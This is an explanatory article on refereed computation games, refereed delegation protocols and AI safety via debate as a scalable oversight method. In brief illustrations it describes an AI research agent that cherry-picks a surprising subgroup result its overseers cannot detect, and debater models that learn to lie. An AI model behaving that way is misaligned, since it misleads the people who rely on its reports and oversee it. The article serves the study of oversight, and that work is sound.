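# From refereed computation games to AI safety via debate

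## How a weak referee can judge two stronger provers

A refereed game is a protocol in which two powerful parties defend opposite answers to one question before a referee with far less computing power than either. Complexity theorists, who classify problems by the time and memory they require, have proved theorems about such games since the 1970s. Their main finding is that the referee can correctly answer questions it could not have settled alone. People face the same practical problem when they have to judge work they could not do themselves. A judge chooses between two accounts of a company's books that took each side's accountants a year to prepare, and a voter chooses between two economic programmes without being able to run the forecasts. The games later became the model for debate, a 2018 proposal for supervising AI systems by having two of them argue before a human judge.

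### Provers, referees and complexity classes

Theorists call the powerful parties provers. A prover argues for an answer, and the referee does not trust it. The referee, which most papers call the verifier, follows its instructions faithfully but has little time. It runs in polynomial time, which means it takes at most about n^c steps on an input of n symbols, for some fixed number c. The classical theory doesn't limit the provers' computing power.

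The questions all have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a formula is true or whether White can force a win from a given position. A good protocol is complete, meaning that the honest defender of a true claim can win whatever the other side does, and sound, meaning that a false claim loses whatever its defender does. If the referee tosses coins, both guarantees hold only with high probability. With two opposed provers, soundness depends on the second prover, who has to refute the false claim.

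An oracle is a black box that answers questions of some fixed kind in a single step. Some early papers on refereed games also use the word in a different sense, to mean the provers themselves.

Five classes of questions matter for what follows:

- P: a machine can find the answer in polynomial time.
- NP: every yes answer has a short proof that a machine can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE: a machine can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
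- EXP: a machine can find the answer in exponential time, that is, in 2^p(n) steps for some polynomial p.
- NEXP: every yes answer has a proof, possibly of exponential length, that a machine can check in exponential time.

Each class contains the one before it. Theorists believe that each is also strictly larger, but they have proved this only for pairs further apart, such as P and EXP. So when a theorem shows that a polynomial-time referee can get the right answer to every PSPACE question, this is more than the referee could do alone only if P and PSPACE differ, which almost everyone believes but nobody has proved.

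### The game on quantified formulas

The standard example of a refereed game uses a logical formula that combines variables, each of which can be true or false. A list in front of the formula introduces each variable with either "there exists" (∃) or "for all" (∀). Deciding whether the resulting statement is true is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

Feigenbaum (1998) describes the corresponding game in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*. Player 1 claims that the statement is true and picks values for the ∃ variables. Player 0 claims that it is false and picks values for the ∀ variables. They move in the order of the list, and each sees all earlier moves. Once every variable has a value, the referee evaluates the formula with those values. Player 1 wins if the result is true.

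Here is a small true statement:

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (y or z) and (not-y or not-z)

Player 1 opens with x = true, which satisfies the first bracket whatever y and z are. If player 0 answers y = true, the second bracket also holds, and player 1 picks z = false to satisfy the third. If player 0 answers y = false, player 1 picks z = true and all three brackets again hold, so player 1 wins either way.

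Now move z forward in the list, so that player 1 has to choose it before seeing y:

∃x ∃z ∀y: (x or y) and (y or z) and (not-y or not-z)

This statement is false. Player 1 opens with x = true as before. If it then sets z = true, player 0 replies y = true and the third bracket fails. If it sets z = false, player 0 replies y = false and the second bracket fails. The choice of x makes no difference.

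In both games the referee checked only one of the eight assignments. With 100 variables there are about 1.3 × 10^30 assignments, but the game still takes only 100 moves and one evaluation. The referee can ignore the other assignments because each player chooses the moves that lead to its best outcome, so evaluating the one assignment they reach is enough to determine the answer.

That inference holds only if the player on the correct side plays well. In the true statement, player 1 could have blundered by choosing x = false. Player 0 would have replied y = false, the first bracket would have failed, and the referee would have ruled against a true claim. Playing well is itself PSPACE-hard, and the referee needs little computation because the players do that work.

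### Why these games capture PSPACE exactly

In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer showed that the formula game is typical of a whole class. They defined an alternating machine, which can branch in two ways. At an existential branch the machine accepts if at least one continuation accepts, and at a universal branch it accepts only if all of them do. Such a machine describes a game in which player 1 chooses at the existential branches and player 0 at the universal ones. They proved that alternating machines running in polynomial time decide exactly the questions in PSPACE. So a polynomial-time referee who watches two unlimited players exchange polynomially many short public messages can decide everything in PSPACE and nothing else.

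One half of the proof shows that any problem such a game can decide is in PSPACE. All possible plays form a tree, with a branch for every move. The tree has exponentially many leaves, but each path from the root to a leaf is short. A machine can go through the tree one path at a time, work out who wins from each position, and reuse the same memory for the next path. It only needs to store its current place in the tree. This may take exponential time, which PSPACE allows.

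The other half requires turning an arbitrary PSPACE computation into a short game. A machine with S cells of memory has at most c^S configurations, for some constant c, where a configuration is a complete snapshot of its memory and state. If the machine ever accepts, it does so within c^S steps. Player 1 claims that the machine gets from its starting configuration to an accepting one in that many steps, and names the configuration at the halfway point. Player 0 picks whichever half it disbelieves, player 1 names a midpoint of that half, and this binary search continues until a single machine step remains, which the referee checks. If the original claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint player 1 names, so player 0 can always pick a false half. The number of rounds is proportional to S, and so is the time needed to write down a configuration, so the whole game takes time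 proportional to S².

The referee can judge a debate without reading most of it. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagined a voter too busy to hear more than a few bits of a debate between two candidates. They proved that a referee who tosses a logarithmic number of coins and reads a constant number of bits of the transcript can still decide every question in PSPACE correctly with high probability. This works because the players encode their moves redundantly.

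### Two lawyers before a judge

In the games so far, the two players have fixed roles. *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1990) instead considers a referee who consults several experts of unlimited power and knows only that at least one of them is truthful. The motivating example is a court case in which two lawyers have studied the details at length and the judge has little time. One lawyer gains if the judge gets the facts right and the other gains if the judge gets them wrong, but the judge does not know which is which.

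Their first protocol covers NP questions. The referee asks every prover for a proof that the answer is yes. It answers yes if it receives a valid proof and no otherwise, because the honest prover would have sent a valid proof if one existed. With only a single untrusted prover, the referee could not safely conclude that the answer is no, since the prover might be withholding a valid proof.

For PSPACE questions, the referee sends both provers the opening position of a game and asks which side wins. If they disagree, the referee has them play the game, asking the prover who backs White for a move, updating the board, sending the new position to the prover who backs Black, and continuing until the game ends. The truthful prover has picked the side that can force a win and plays it perfectly, so the winner of the match gave the right answer. With more than two provers, the referee has two who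 disagree play each other, discards the loser and repeats. Each match eliminates a dishonest prover because the truthful one never loses.

If both provers give the same answer at the start, the referee accepts it without a match. The referee would therefore accept a false answer if both provers gave it, and only the assumption that one of them is truthful rules this out.

The referee's task is harder when it doesn't know which prover sent each answer. A dishonest prover can give the correct answer and then discredit it by defending it with bad moves, and the referee can't tell this from the honest prover's defence. Feige and colleagues still found a protocol for all of PSPACE, in which the referee keeps a table of many positions in play at once and needs no randomness.

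They also found that if, in every round, the cheating prover sees the honest prover's message before choosing its own, the referee cannot decide problems beyond PSPACE, even with secret coin tosses. This is again because a machine with polynomial memory can search the tree of all possible conversations, this time averaging over the referee's coin tosses.

The limit on what the referee can decide depends on what each prover sees. If the order is reversed, so that the honest prover always sees the cheat's message first, the referee can settle any question with one bit from each prover. The honest prover sends the same bit as the cheat if the answer is no and the opposite bit if it is yes, and the referee compares the two. This trick is impractical because it assumes that the honest prover speaks last. Feige and colleagues left open the natural intermediate case, in which neither prover sees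 the messages between the other prover and the referee.

### Private conversations with each prover

Later authors who write simply "refereed games" mean this private version. Gutoski and Watrous (2004) define it in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*. A yes-prover and a no-prover each exchange messages with a polynomial-time referee, and neither sees the other's conversation. If the true answer is yes, some yes-prover wins against every no-prover with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the permitted error. If the true answer is no, some no-prover wins against every yes-prover with probability at least 1 − ε.

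Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian settled the power of these games in two cases in *Making Games Short* (1997). Kol and Raz (2014) state both results in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*. With one round, meaning one question to each prover and one reply from each, the referee can decide exactly PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, it can decide exactly EXP. Privacy can therefore shorten a long public argument to a single exchange, or keep the length and let the referee decide a class that public arguments are believed not to reach. The power of games between these two lengths is less clear. Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, still listed the power of games with a constant number of turns, three or more, as an open question.

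Secrecy helps because walking through the game tree one path at a time no longer gives the value of the game. Suppose each prover sends the referee one bit, and the first prover wins if the bits match. If the messages are public, whoever speaks second always wins. If they are private, neither prover has a bit that guarantees a win, so the best each can do is toss a coin, and each wins half the time. In a public game, every position has a definite winner, which you can work out by looking only at the moves that could follow. In a private game, a prover has to act the same way in all the situations it can't tell apart, so its best move in one depends on what happens in the others.

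Any problem the referee can decide with private questions is in EXP, because a machine can solve the game in exponential time. The game tree has exponentially many positions, and an algorithm by Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo solves two-player games with hidden information in time polynomial in the size of the tree. Gutoski and Watrous credit them with this upper bound.

The referee questions the two provers privately, much as a detective questions two people in separate rooms. *Alternation in Interaction* (Kiwi, Lund and colleagues, 1995) gives an example, although its rules differ from Feige and Kilian's in that the first prover fixes its strategy and the second knows that strategy. The first prover claims to have consistent answers to a large set of questions. The referee picks two related questions, sends one of them, chosen at random, to the first prover, then sends both to the second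 prover and asks how the first would answer each.

If the first prover's claim is true, its two answers are consistent, and the second prover can make them look inconsistent only by misreporting at least one. The second prover does not know which question the first received, so the referee catches the lie with probability at least 1/2. If the claim is false, the second prover reports both answers truthfully, which reveals that they are inconsistent. The referee therefore learns two of the first prover's answers after asking it for only one. Kiwi and colleagues reduce the remaining error by running many copies together, and they show that a voter with this kind of private access can decide every problem in NEXP.

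As Gutoski and Watrous note, Feige and Kilian's protocol for EXP uses a heavier tool, arithmetisation, which replaces logical formulas and tables of bits with polynomials over a finite set of numbers. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point, so a lie about one entry of an enormous table becomes a lie about nearly every point of a polynomial, and a random spot check will probably catch it. Some such tool is necessary because an exponential-time computation can fill exponentially many memory cells. No prover could send the referee even one complete snapshot of them, so the halving game for PSPACE fails at its first move.

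Hidden messages do not always add power. In *The Complexity of Debate Checking* (2014), Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz studied a referee who asks no questions and only reads the dialogue afterwards, while one side may hide some of its messages from the other. With a polynomial-time referee, this still gives only PSPACE, because a hidden message cannot influence the player who does not see it. Its sender therefore loses nothing by postponing it to the end, and the game becomes a public one. Going from PSPACE to EXP requires a referee who asks questions in private over many rounds.

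The referee's power depends on whether a prover knows its opponent's strategy, as well as on whether it sees its opponent's messages. In a small version of the game, with few coin tosses and answers of constant length, Kiwi and colleagues found that the referee can decide every problem in NP if the first prover's strategy is fixed and known to the second. If both provers may randomise, so that neither can predict the other's answers, the referee can decide only problems in P, which it could do without provers.

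### One prover, allied provers and rival provers

A weak referee can also use a single prover with no opponent. In an interactive proof, the prover tries to make the referee accept, and the referee protects itself by asking random questions. When Feige and colleagues wrote the two-lawyers paper, theorists believed that this arrangement was weak, so the ability of rival provers to reach PSPACE looked like a real advantage in power. Within a few years, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, and then Shamir, who had co-written the two-lawyers paper, proved that one prover is enough for all of PSPACE. Theorists write this result as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of questions with interactive proofs.

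The single-prover result is much harder to prove than the one for the formula game. A false formula may have only one reply among billions that makes player 1 lose, and if a coin replaced player 0, random play would almost never find it. Arithmetisation solves this by spreading the falsehood over nearly all possible questions, but it requires the referee to use randomness and the protocol to work with the internal structure of the computation. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) showed in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that IP and PSPACE differ for almost every oracle that all parties could be given access to.

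With two competing provers, the referee can decide any problem in PSPACE without randomness or algebra. It only relays their moves and evaluates one formula. With a single prover, a referee without randomness could decide only problems in NP, because the prover could predict every question and write out the whole conversation as a proof.

A third arrangement uses two or more provers who all try to make the referee accept and who cannot communicate once the questioning starts. The referee checks their answers against each other, as a detective compares the statements of two suspects. According to Gutoski's survey of the results, such allied provers let the referee verify a yes answer to any question in NEXP, even with two provers and one round. By this measure they are at least as powerful as rival provers, who let it decide any question in EXP. But the guarantee holds only while the allied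 provers stay isolated, and unless NEXP is closed under complement, which nobody expects, they have no matching way to establish a no answer. In a refereed game, one prover argues for yes and the other for no, so the referee can decide either way.

The arrangements also differ in what they assume about honesty. A single prover, or every member of a team of isolated provers, may lie, and the referee will still reject a false claim with high probability because it catches lies by asking random questions. A referee with two rivals relies on one of them to expose the other's errors. Only one rival can win the game, so anyone who gives a wrong answer faces an opponent with a reason to expose it. The referee need not know where the error is or how to look for it, but the opponent must. If player 0 had chosen y by tossing a coin in the false formula above, player 1 could have set x and z to true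 and won half the time.

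## Refereed delegation: finding the disputed step and checking it

The theorems on refereed games allow the provers unlimited computing power, which real servers don't have. But a company with a long calculation can rent two ordinary servers from rival cloud providers, and if they return different results, it must decide which is right, as the referee does. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) turned the refereed game into a protocol for this situation. It works for any program the servers can finish in reasonable time, and the client gets the right result as long as at least one server is honest. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), uses its title as the name for such protocols.

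The client acts as the referee. It gives both servers the same program and input, and if they return the same result, it accepts that result. If the results differ, the client questions the servers until it finds a single instruction on which they disagree, and then it executes that instruction itself.

### Committing to a machine state

Canetti and colleagues described the protocol for Turing machines, the simple theoretical computers used in complexity theory. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) restates it for a computer with ordinary memory and instructions. A state is again a complete snapshot, now of the computer's memory and registers, and each instruction takes the computer from one state to the next.

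In the halving game for PSPACE, a player could write out the whole state at the midpoint because it was small enough for the referee to read. A server may have gigabytes of memory, so it sends a commitment instead. It makes the commitment with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, often 32 bytes long. The function must be collision-resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output.

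The server hashes every word of its memory (a word is a small unit of fixed size). It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. The result is a hash tree, or Merkle tree, and the hash at the top is the state hash. Changing even one word of the state changes the state hash.

The tree also lets the server prove what one word contains without sending the others. The server sends the word and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the referee recomputes the path to the top. With 2^30 words of memory, about a billion, the proof needs 30 hashes, which is just under a kilobyte. If the recomputed hash matches the state hash, the referee can rely on the word, because a server could fake it only by finding a collision.

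This makes the halving game workable for large memories, but it weakens the guarantee. A server with unlimited computing power could find collisions, so the protocol is only safe against servers with realistic computing power. Theorists call this computational soundness.

### Searching a trillion steps

For example, two servers might run the same program for 2^40 steps, about 1.1 trillion. Server A is honest. At step 700,000,000,000, the machine should add 17 and 25 and store 42, but Server B stores 43 and continues from there, and the hashes of the two final states differ.

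The referee asks both servers for the state hash at the midpoint of the run. If the hashes match, the referee continues with the second half, and if they differ, it continues with the first. It then repeats this on that half.

| Round | Referee asks for the state after step | Hashes | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 549,755,813,888 | match | 2^39 |
| 2 | 824,633,720,832 | differ | 2^38 |
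| 3 | 687,194,767,360 | match | 2^37 |
| 4 | 755,914,244,096 | differ | 2^36 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 40 | 699,999,999,999 | match | 1 |

After 40 rounds the referee has received 80 hashes, about 2.5 kilobytes. The servers agree on the state after step 699,999,999,999 and disagree on the state after the next step.

B can lie about its own run during the search. In round 1 it could send a false hash even though its state at that point was correct. The search would then move into the first half, where B would have to defend a false state. In round 2 it could hide the disagreement by sending the correct hash. The search would then move to the last quarter of the run, where B would still have to explain how a correct state led to its false result.

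Such lies can change which step is disputed, but they can't end the dispute. At every stage, both servers agree on the state at the start of the remaining stretch, which is correct because A is honest. They disagree about the state at the end, so B's version is false. Once only one step remains, B is claiming that a single instruction leads from a correct state to a wrong one.

### Checking one instruction

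The referee now asks one of the servers, say B, for the data needed to carry out the disputed step. Nehab and Teixeira call this an access log. It lists every word that the instruction reads or writes, with its address and its path through the hash tree. An addition might involve six words. The machine reads its place in the program, the instruction and the two numbers, then writes the sum and its new place in the program. The referee checks the words against the state hash that both servers accepted, executes the instruction, updates the state hash and compares the result with B's claim.

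B can't submit a log that will pass. If it submits the true numbers, 17 and 25, the referee stores 42 and gets A's state hash. If it submits 26 in place of 25, the hashes along the path through the tree don't produce the agreed state hash, and the referee rejects the log. If the referee had asked A instead, the log would have passed and A would have won. The referee needs only one addition and a few hundred hashes to settle a dispute about a trillion steps.

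Server A can win by comparing B's transcript with its own correct one. The first place where they differ is B's lie, so A doesn't have to know what the program is for, why B changed the number or where in the run to look. Player 0 in the formula game has no correct transcript to use this way. An argument in ordinary language doesn't have one either, so a flaw in it can be much harder to find.

A has to repeat the work. If it saves the last state on which both servers agreed, it can run forward from there to each new midpoint, and these partial runs add up to less than one full run. It also hashes its whole memory once per round, which in the example means about 43 billion words. For a computation with t steps, s words of memory and hashes of size k, Nehab and Teixeira put the honest server's work on the order of t + k·s·log t and the referee's on the order of k·log t + k·log s. Doubling the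 number of steps adds one round to the search.

### Quin and later implementations

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a prototype called Quin, which applies the protocol to Windows programs for x86 processors. They tested it on live cloud servers with several parameter settings and concluded that the protocol was practical, and efficient for both the servers and the client. This was a harder test than a Turing machine would have been, because the x86 instruction set was not designed for a referee to check. One of their protocols is now in commercial use, according to *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025).

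The best-known use is in blockchains, where designs such as *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) and *Specular* (2022) let a network with little computing power settle disputes about much larger calculations.

Anyone may be able to join a dispute in such systems, so one honest party can face hundreds of cheats. The original protocol handles several servers by repeating the search and eliminating at least one server each time, so 300 cheats could force up to 300 searches. A knockout tournament would need only about nine rounds, but Nehab and Teixeira show that the simple version fails because a cheat can submit the correct final state, join the honest party's side and then lose its match on purpose. Feige and colleagues encountered the same trick in the two-lawyers game.

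Nehab and Teixeira solve this by requiring a stronger commitment at the start. Each party builds a second hash tree, whose lowest level contains the state hashes of the entire run, and commits to the hash at the top. Parties with the same commitment form a team. The referee checks every answer during the search against the commitment, so team members can no longer give different answers and a saboteur can't make its team lose. To save work, the parties first record only one state in every 2^24 (about 16.8 million), and fill in the gaps where a dispute arises.

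They tested the method on a program that computes electricity bills for 100 households from minute-by-minute meter readings. It ran under Linux on an emulated processor and took 10,248,000,888 instructions. One honest party faced 300 dishonest ones, which changed the final bills or tampered with the readings before or after the program had checked the readings' signatures. The honest party won the tournament, which took 128 minutes. Building the first commitment raised the program's running time from 109 to 250 seconds. All the parties ran on one 48-core computer, so these times don't include real network delays.

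### Fewer rounds for shallow circuits

Some computations can be checked in a single round, in which the client sends each server one question and gets one reply. *Two protocols for delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2012) gives such a protocol for shallow circuits. A circuit is a network of logic gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output. In a shallow circuit, the depth grows only like a power of the logarithm of the input length. The circuits must also be regular enough for a machine with very little memory to generate their description. The protocol uses arithmetisation instead of hashing, so even servers with unlimited computing power can mislead the client only with small probability. At the time, no known one-round protocol with a single server offered that guarantee.

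Kol and Raz independently found a similar one-round protocol and proposed it for delegating work to "competing clouds". They also showed that using more rounds can reduce communication. For a circuit with s gates and depth d, a protocol with r rounds needs about d^(1/r) bits, times a power of log s. Ignoring the log factor, a circuit of depth one million needs a million bits with one round, a thousand with two and a hundred with three. The client must evaluate a polynomial version of its input at one random point, which takes little more time than reading the input.

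These protocols suit work that many processors can do in parallel. A program whose trillion steps each depend on the one before may become a circuit about a trillion gates deep. The client would then have to handle at least a trillion bits in one round, while the halving search takes 40 short rounds.

### Five conditions for an exact verdict

The referee in the halving game never rules against an honest server unless there is a hash collision. This holds only if the parties agree on the program, its steps are deterministic, the servers commit to their states, the referee can check one step with little computation, and at least one server is honest and able to redo the computation.

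If each server received only a task, such as forecasting next year's sales, and wrote its own program, their states would differ from the start even if neither had lied. The referee would have no rule for deciding which state should come next. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti and colleagues note that refereed delegation is meant for fully specified deterministic computations on inputs the referee can read in full, and they design an alternative for a case that doesn't meet these conditions. Their referee has to pick the more accurate of two models that predict how proteins interact. It can't see how the models work, and checking a prediction takes an expensive laboratory experiment. Two provers help it draw random test cases on which the models disagree, and report the true answer for each. If their reports conflict, the referee runs one disputed experiment itself and believes the prover who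 was right about it.

A halving game keeps the provers from rigging the sample. One prover states the sum of some quantity over all 2^d inputs and over each half of them. The other prover names a half with a wrong sum, and the game continues on that half. After d rounds, a single input is left for the referee to look up. So the search can work without an agreed program if the referee can look up the value at that input. But an honest prover may have to check exponentially many inputs, and Canetti and colleagues prove that a general protocol with their strongest accuracy guarantee can't avoid this if the models are black boxes.

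Determinism fails easily because computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, which makes the order of additions matter. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6. Graphics processors, which do most machine learning computation, run many operations in parallel, and *TAO* (2025) lists this among the reasons why the same neural network gives slightly different results on different hardware. Two honest servers would then report different state hashes, and the referee would rule against one of them because of a rounding error. *Verde* (2025), which adapts refereed delegation to machine learning, avoids this with a software library that forces every machine to compute the same result. *TAO* instead sets a tolerance for each type of operation and looks for the operation where the servers differ by more than that. This lets servers use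 their hardware as it is, but the referee can't catch a server whose false results are close enough to the correct ones to pass for rounding error.

The commitments stop B from presenting a different memory at the end from the one it committed to. If they used an ordinary checksum instead of a collision-resistant hash, B could construct a second memory that has the same checksum but contains 26 where the real one contains 25. B would agree with A on the checksum, then present the false memory when the referee asked for the inputs of the disputed step. The referee could catch this only by rerunning the computation up to that step.

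The referee must be able to carry out the step where the search ends, or it can't choose between the two conflicting claims. *TAO* runs into this problem because existing systems can't step through a graphics processor's program one instruction at a time. Its search therefore ends at a whole operation of the neural network, such as a matrix multiplication. The final check is whether the claimed result lies within a proven bound on rounding error. Where that bound is too loose to be useful, a committee votes on whether the result is consistent with the errors measured in earlier tests, so the verdict is only as reliable as the committee.

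The last condition is that at least one server must be honest. As in the two-lawyers game, the referee accepts a false result if both servers return it. This can happen without collusion, and *Verde* warns that servers in the same data centre can suffer related faults. If both servers lie in different ways, the search still produces a winner, but the winner has only shown that it executed one instruction correctly, and its final result may be wrong. An honest server must also be fast enough to redo the work. In Nehab and Teixeira's tournament, a team that misses a deadline is eliminated even if its answer was right.

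## AI safety via debate: the referee becomes a human judge

Refereed delegation works because both servers run the same program, which determines the correct output of each step. Nobody has a program that can tell whether a contract protects the client or whether a study's conclusions follow from its data. People have to judge such work themselves, and AI systems now produce some that even experts struggle to check.

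### Supervising work that people cannot check

Developers train AI systems partly on human ratings. The system produces an answer, a person scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the person misses an error, training rewards it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that does a research project in quantitative social science. The agent could calculate statistics for hundreds of subgroups and write its paper about whichever one looks most surprising. A reader who sees only the finished paper may have no way to tell that the agent chose its result this way.

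Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on work that people can't judge directly. According to *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, such a method must reward the behaviour that developers intend even when people can't judge it efficiently. Li and colleagues add that these methods use AI systems' growing abilities to help people supervise those same systems.

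*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) motivates its proposal by comparing how much a person can contribute to different tasks. A person can show a robot how to pick up a block, and the robot can imitate the movement. Few people could steer a robot through a backflip joint by joint, but anyone can see whether it has done one. On harder tasks, a person may read an answer with its full explanation and still miss a subtle flaw. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong in a way the person can't see, and so might the reply to the criticism. Continuing this exchange leads naturally to a debate, in which two systems attack each other's arguments until the person knows enough to decide.

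### The rules of the debate game

The simplest version has two debaters and a human judge:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "choose the debater who said the most useful true thing".
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to win as often as possible.

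Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have picked Bali after Bob's answer, Alaska after Alice's objection and Bali again after the reply. The debate therefore ends when one debater sees nothing more to say that could change the judge's mind and gives up, rather than when the judge feels sure.

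The debaters follow one line of argument, just as the players of the formula game reach only one assignment of the variables, so they never list all the advantages of each place. Alice also can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because Bob only had to show that Bali is better than Alaska. Changing one's mind like this would be reasonable in a human conversation, but Irving and colleagues are interested in debaters that open with their best answer.

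Some questions and answers, such as a 100-page report or an enormous photograph, are too large for the judge to examine in full. The debaters can show the judge small parts of them instead. These parts must be genuine, since the judge can't settle a dispute about a photograph if a debater can invent what it shows.

Developers would train the debaters by self-play, in which a model plays against a copy of itself and learns from the results. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level, learned this way. A novice can't tell whether a single AlphaZero move is good, but two copies can play on from that move, and the novice can count the score at the end. Self-play also keeps the opponents evenly matched, so a debater that produces nonsense early in training faces an opponent that does too.

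Irving and colleagues warn that this training could cycle. Both debaters might learn to be honest and then lose the ability to expose lies, because they no longer encounter any. One of them could then start lying again and win for a while.

People can't judge every training debate, so a model that has learned to predict human verdicts could judge most of them. After training, users could take a debater's answer without running a debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes still running the debate after training, without a human judge, and trusting the first model's answer only if the second finds no flaw in it.

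The parts of a refereed game correspond to the parts of an AI debate as follows:

| Refereed game | AI debate |
|---|---|
| Two provers with unlimited computing power | Two copies of a trained model |
| A referee that runs in polynomial time | A human judge, or a model that predicts the judge's verdicts |
| Messages in a fixed format | Short statements in ordinary language |
| Perfect play | The best play that self-play training can find |
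| Evaluating a formula at the end | Deciding which debater was more truthful and useful |

### DEBATE = PSPACE

To state a theorem about debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads the question and the debaters' statements and returns true or false. They prove that for every problem in PSPACE, there is an H for which perfect play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

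The proof takes only a few lines. Any yes-or-no question q in PSPACE can be turned into a statement of the form

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ ...: H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, ...)

which is true exactly when the answer to q is yes. This is the game on quantified formulas again, with statements in place of truth values. Alice argues for yes as player 1, Bob argues for no as player 0, and the judge computes H at the end, so the debater with the right answer can always force a win. As before, such debates can't decide anything outside PSPACE.

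By 2018, complexity theorists had known this result for four decades. In *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Drucker traces it to 1976 work by Chandra and Stockmeyer and already calls the two players debaters. The new idea in 2018 was to replace H with a person and the players with trained models.

Irving and colleagues also match the number of statements in the debate to a complexity class and a way of training AI systems:

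| Statements before the verdict | What the judge's verdict can settle | Class | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P | Supervised learning: the model imitates human answers |
| One | ∃x: H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning: people reward the answers they approve of |
| Two | ∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Games with two moves |
| A fixed number n | n alternating quantifiers | ΣₙP | Games with n moves |
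| Polynomially many | Polynomially many alternating quantifiers | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

The holiday question shows what the second statement adds. Suppose the judge can reliably tell which of any two destinations is better. If only Alice makes a suggestion, the judge can tell whether it sounds pleasant but not whether somewhere better exists. If Bob can reply with any other place, Alice can be sure of winning only by naming the best destination in the world, because otherwise Bob can name a better one. Two statements are enough here, no matter how many destinations there are.

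Longer debates can settle questions about huge collections. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are actually 25. The judge asks her to split the total, and she says 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. These add up to 26, so at least one must be wrong. Bob points to the upper part, and Alice has to split that too. If Bob always picks a part with a false count, the dispute might narrow to 76–100, 88–100, 88–94, 88–91, 90–91 and finally 91. Alice is now claiming that 91 is prime, and the judge finds that it is 7 × 13. For numbers up to a trillion, the same debate takes about 40 rounds.

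In this example the judge adds a few numbers and tests one of them, so the verdict doesn't depend on opinion. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem gives them reason to hope that a weak judge need not limit what AI systems can learn to do. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake.

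### The bet that lies are harder to defend than to refute

The proposal's usefulness depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say it is an empirical question whether this holds in a given setting. If it does, they hope that honesty will be the winning strategy, that self-play will find it, and that the resulting systems will be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures.

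The theorem doesn't prove this claim. It guarantees that Bob has a winning reply when Alice's answer is false, but it assumes he has unlimited computing power to find it. A real debater has limited computing power, and the opponent may have chosen the lie because the reply is hard to find.

The theorem also treats H as the standard of truth. If a judge refuses to believe that flying is safer than driving, perfect play leads to whatever answer follows from that disbelief. Belief bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to judge arguments by prior beliefs instead of by logic. Irving and colleagues think that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits the result, but they don't know whether people reach that level.

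They had some informal evidence for their claim, though not from a controlled experiment. In a game they played at OpenAI, two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was before a judge who couldn't see it. The two players could say anything, true or false, and each could reveal one genuine pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the rectangle, so Bob now needs an explanation for that too. The argument narrows until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a web page that accompanied the paper, reports that the honest player tended to win, although the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar.

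The rules also favour the critic, who needs to find only one flaw. This makes short debates possible, but it causes trouble when a conclusion rests on many pieces of weak evidence. A doctor may correctly diagnose an illness from ten symptoms that each prove little alone. If Bob can win by showing that one symptom has another possible cause, he can defeat a correct diagnosis. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters should state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it. They note that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge and that this approach would need testing.

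Another difficulty is that some questions can't be settled in a debate of the permitted length. The judge should then reward a debater who says so and can defend that claim. For example, in a game limited to 100 moves, Alice claims that the outcome can't be settled in time, then plays to prolong the game. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. But if judges accept such claims too easily, debaters will claim ignorance about everything.

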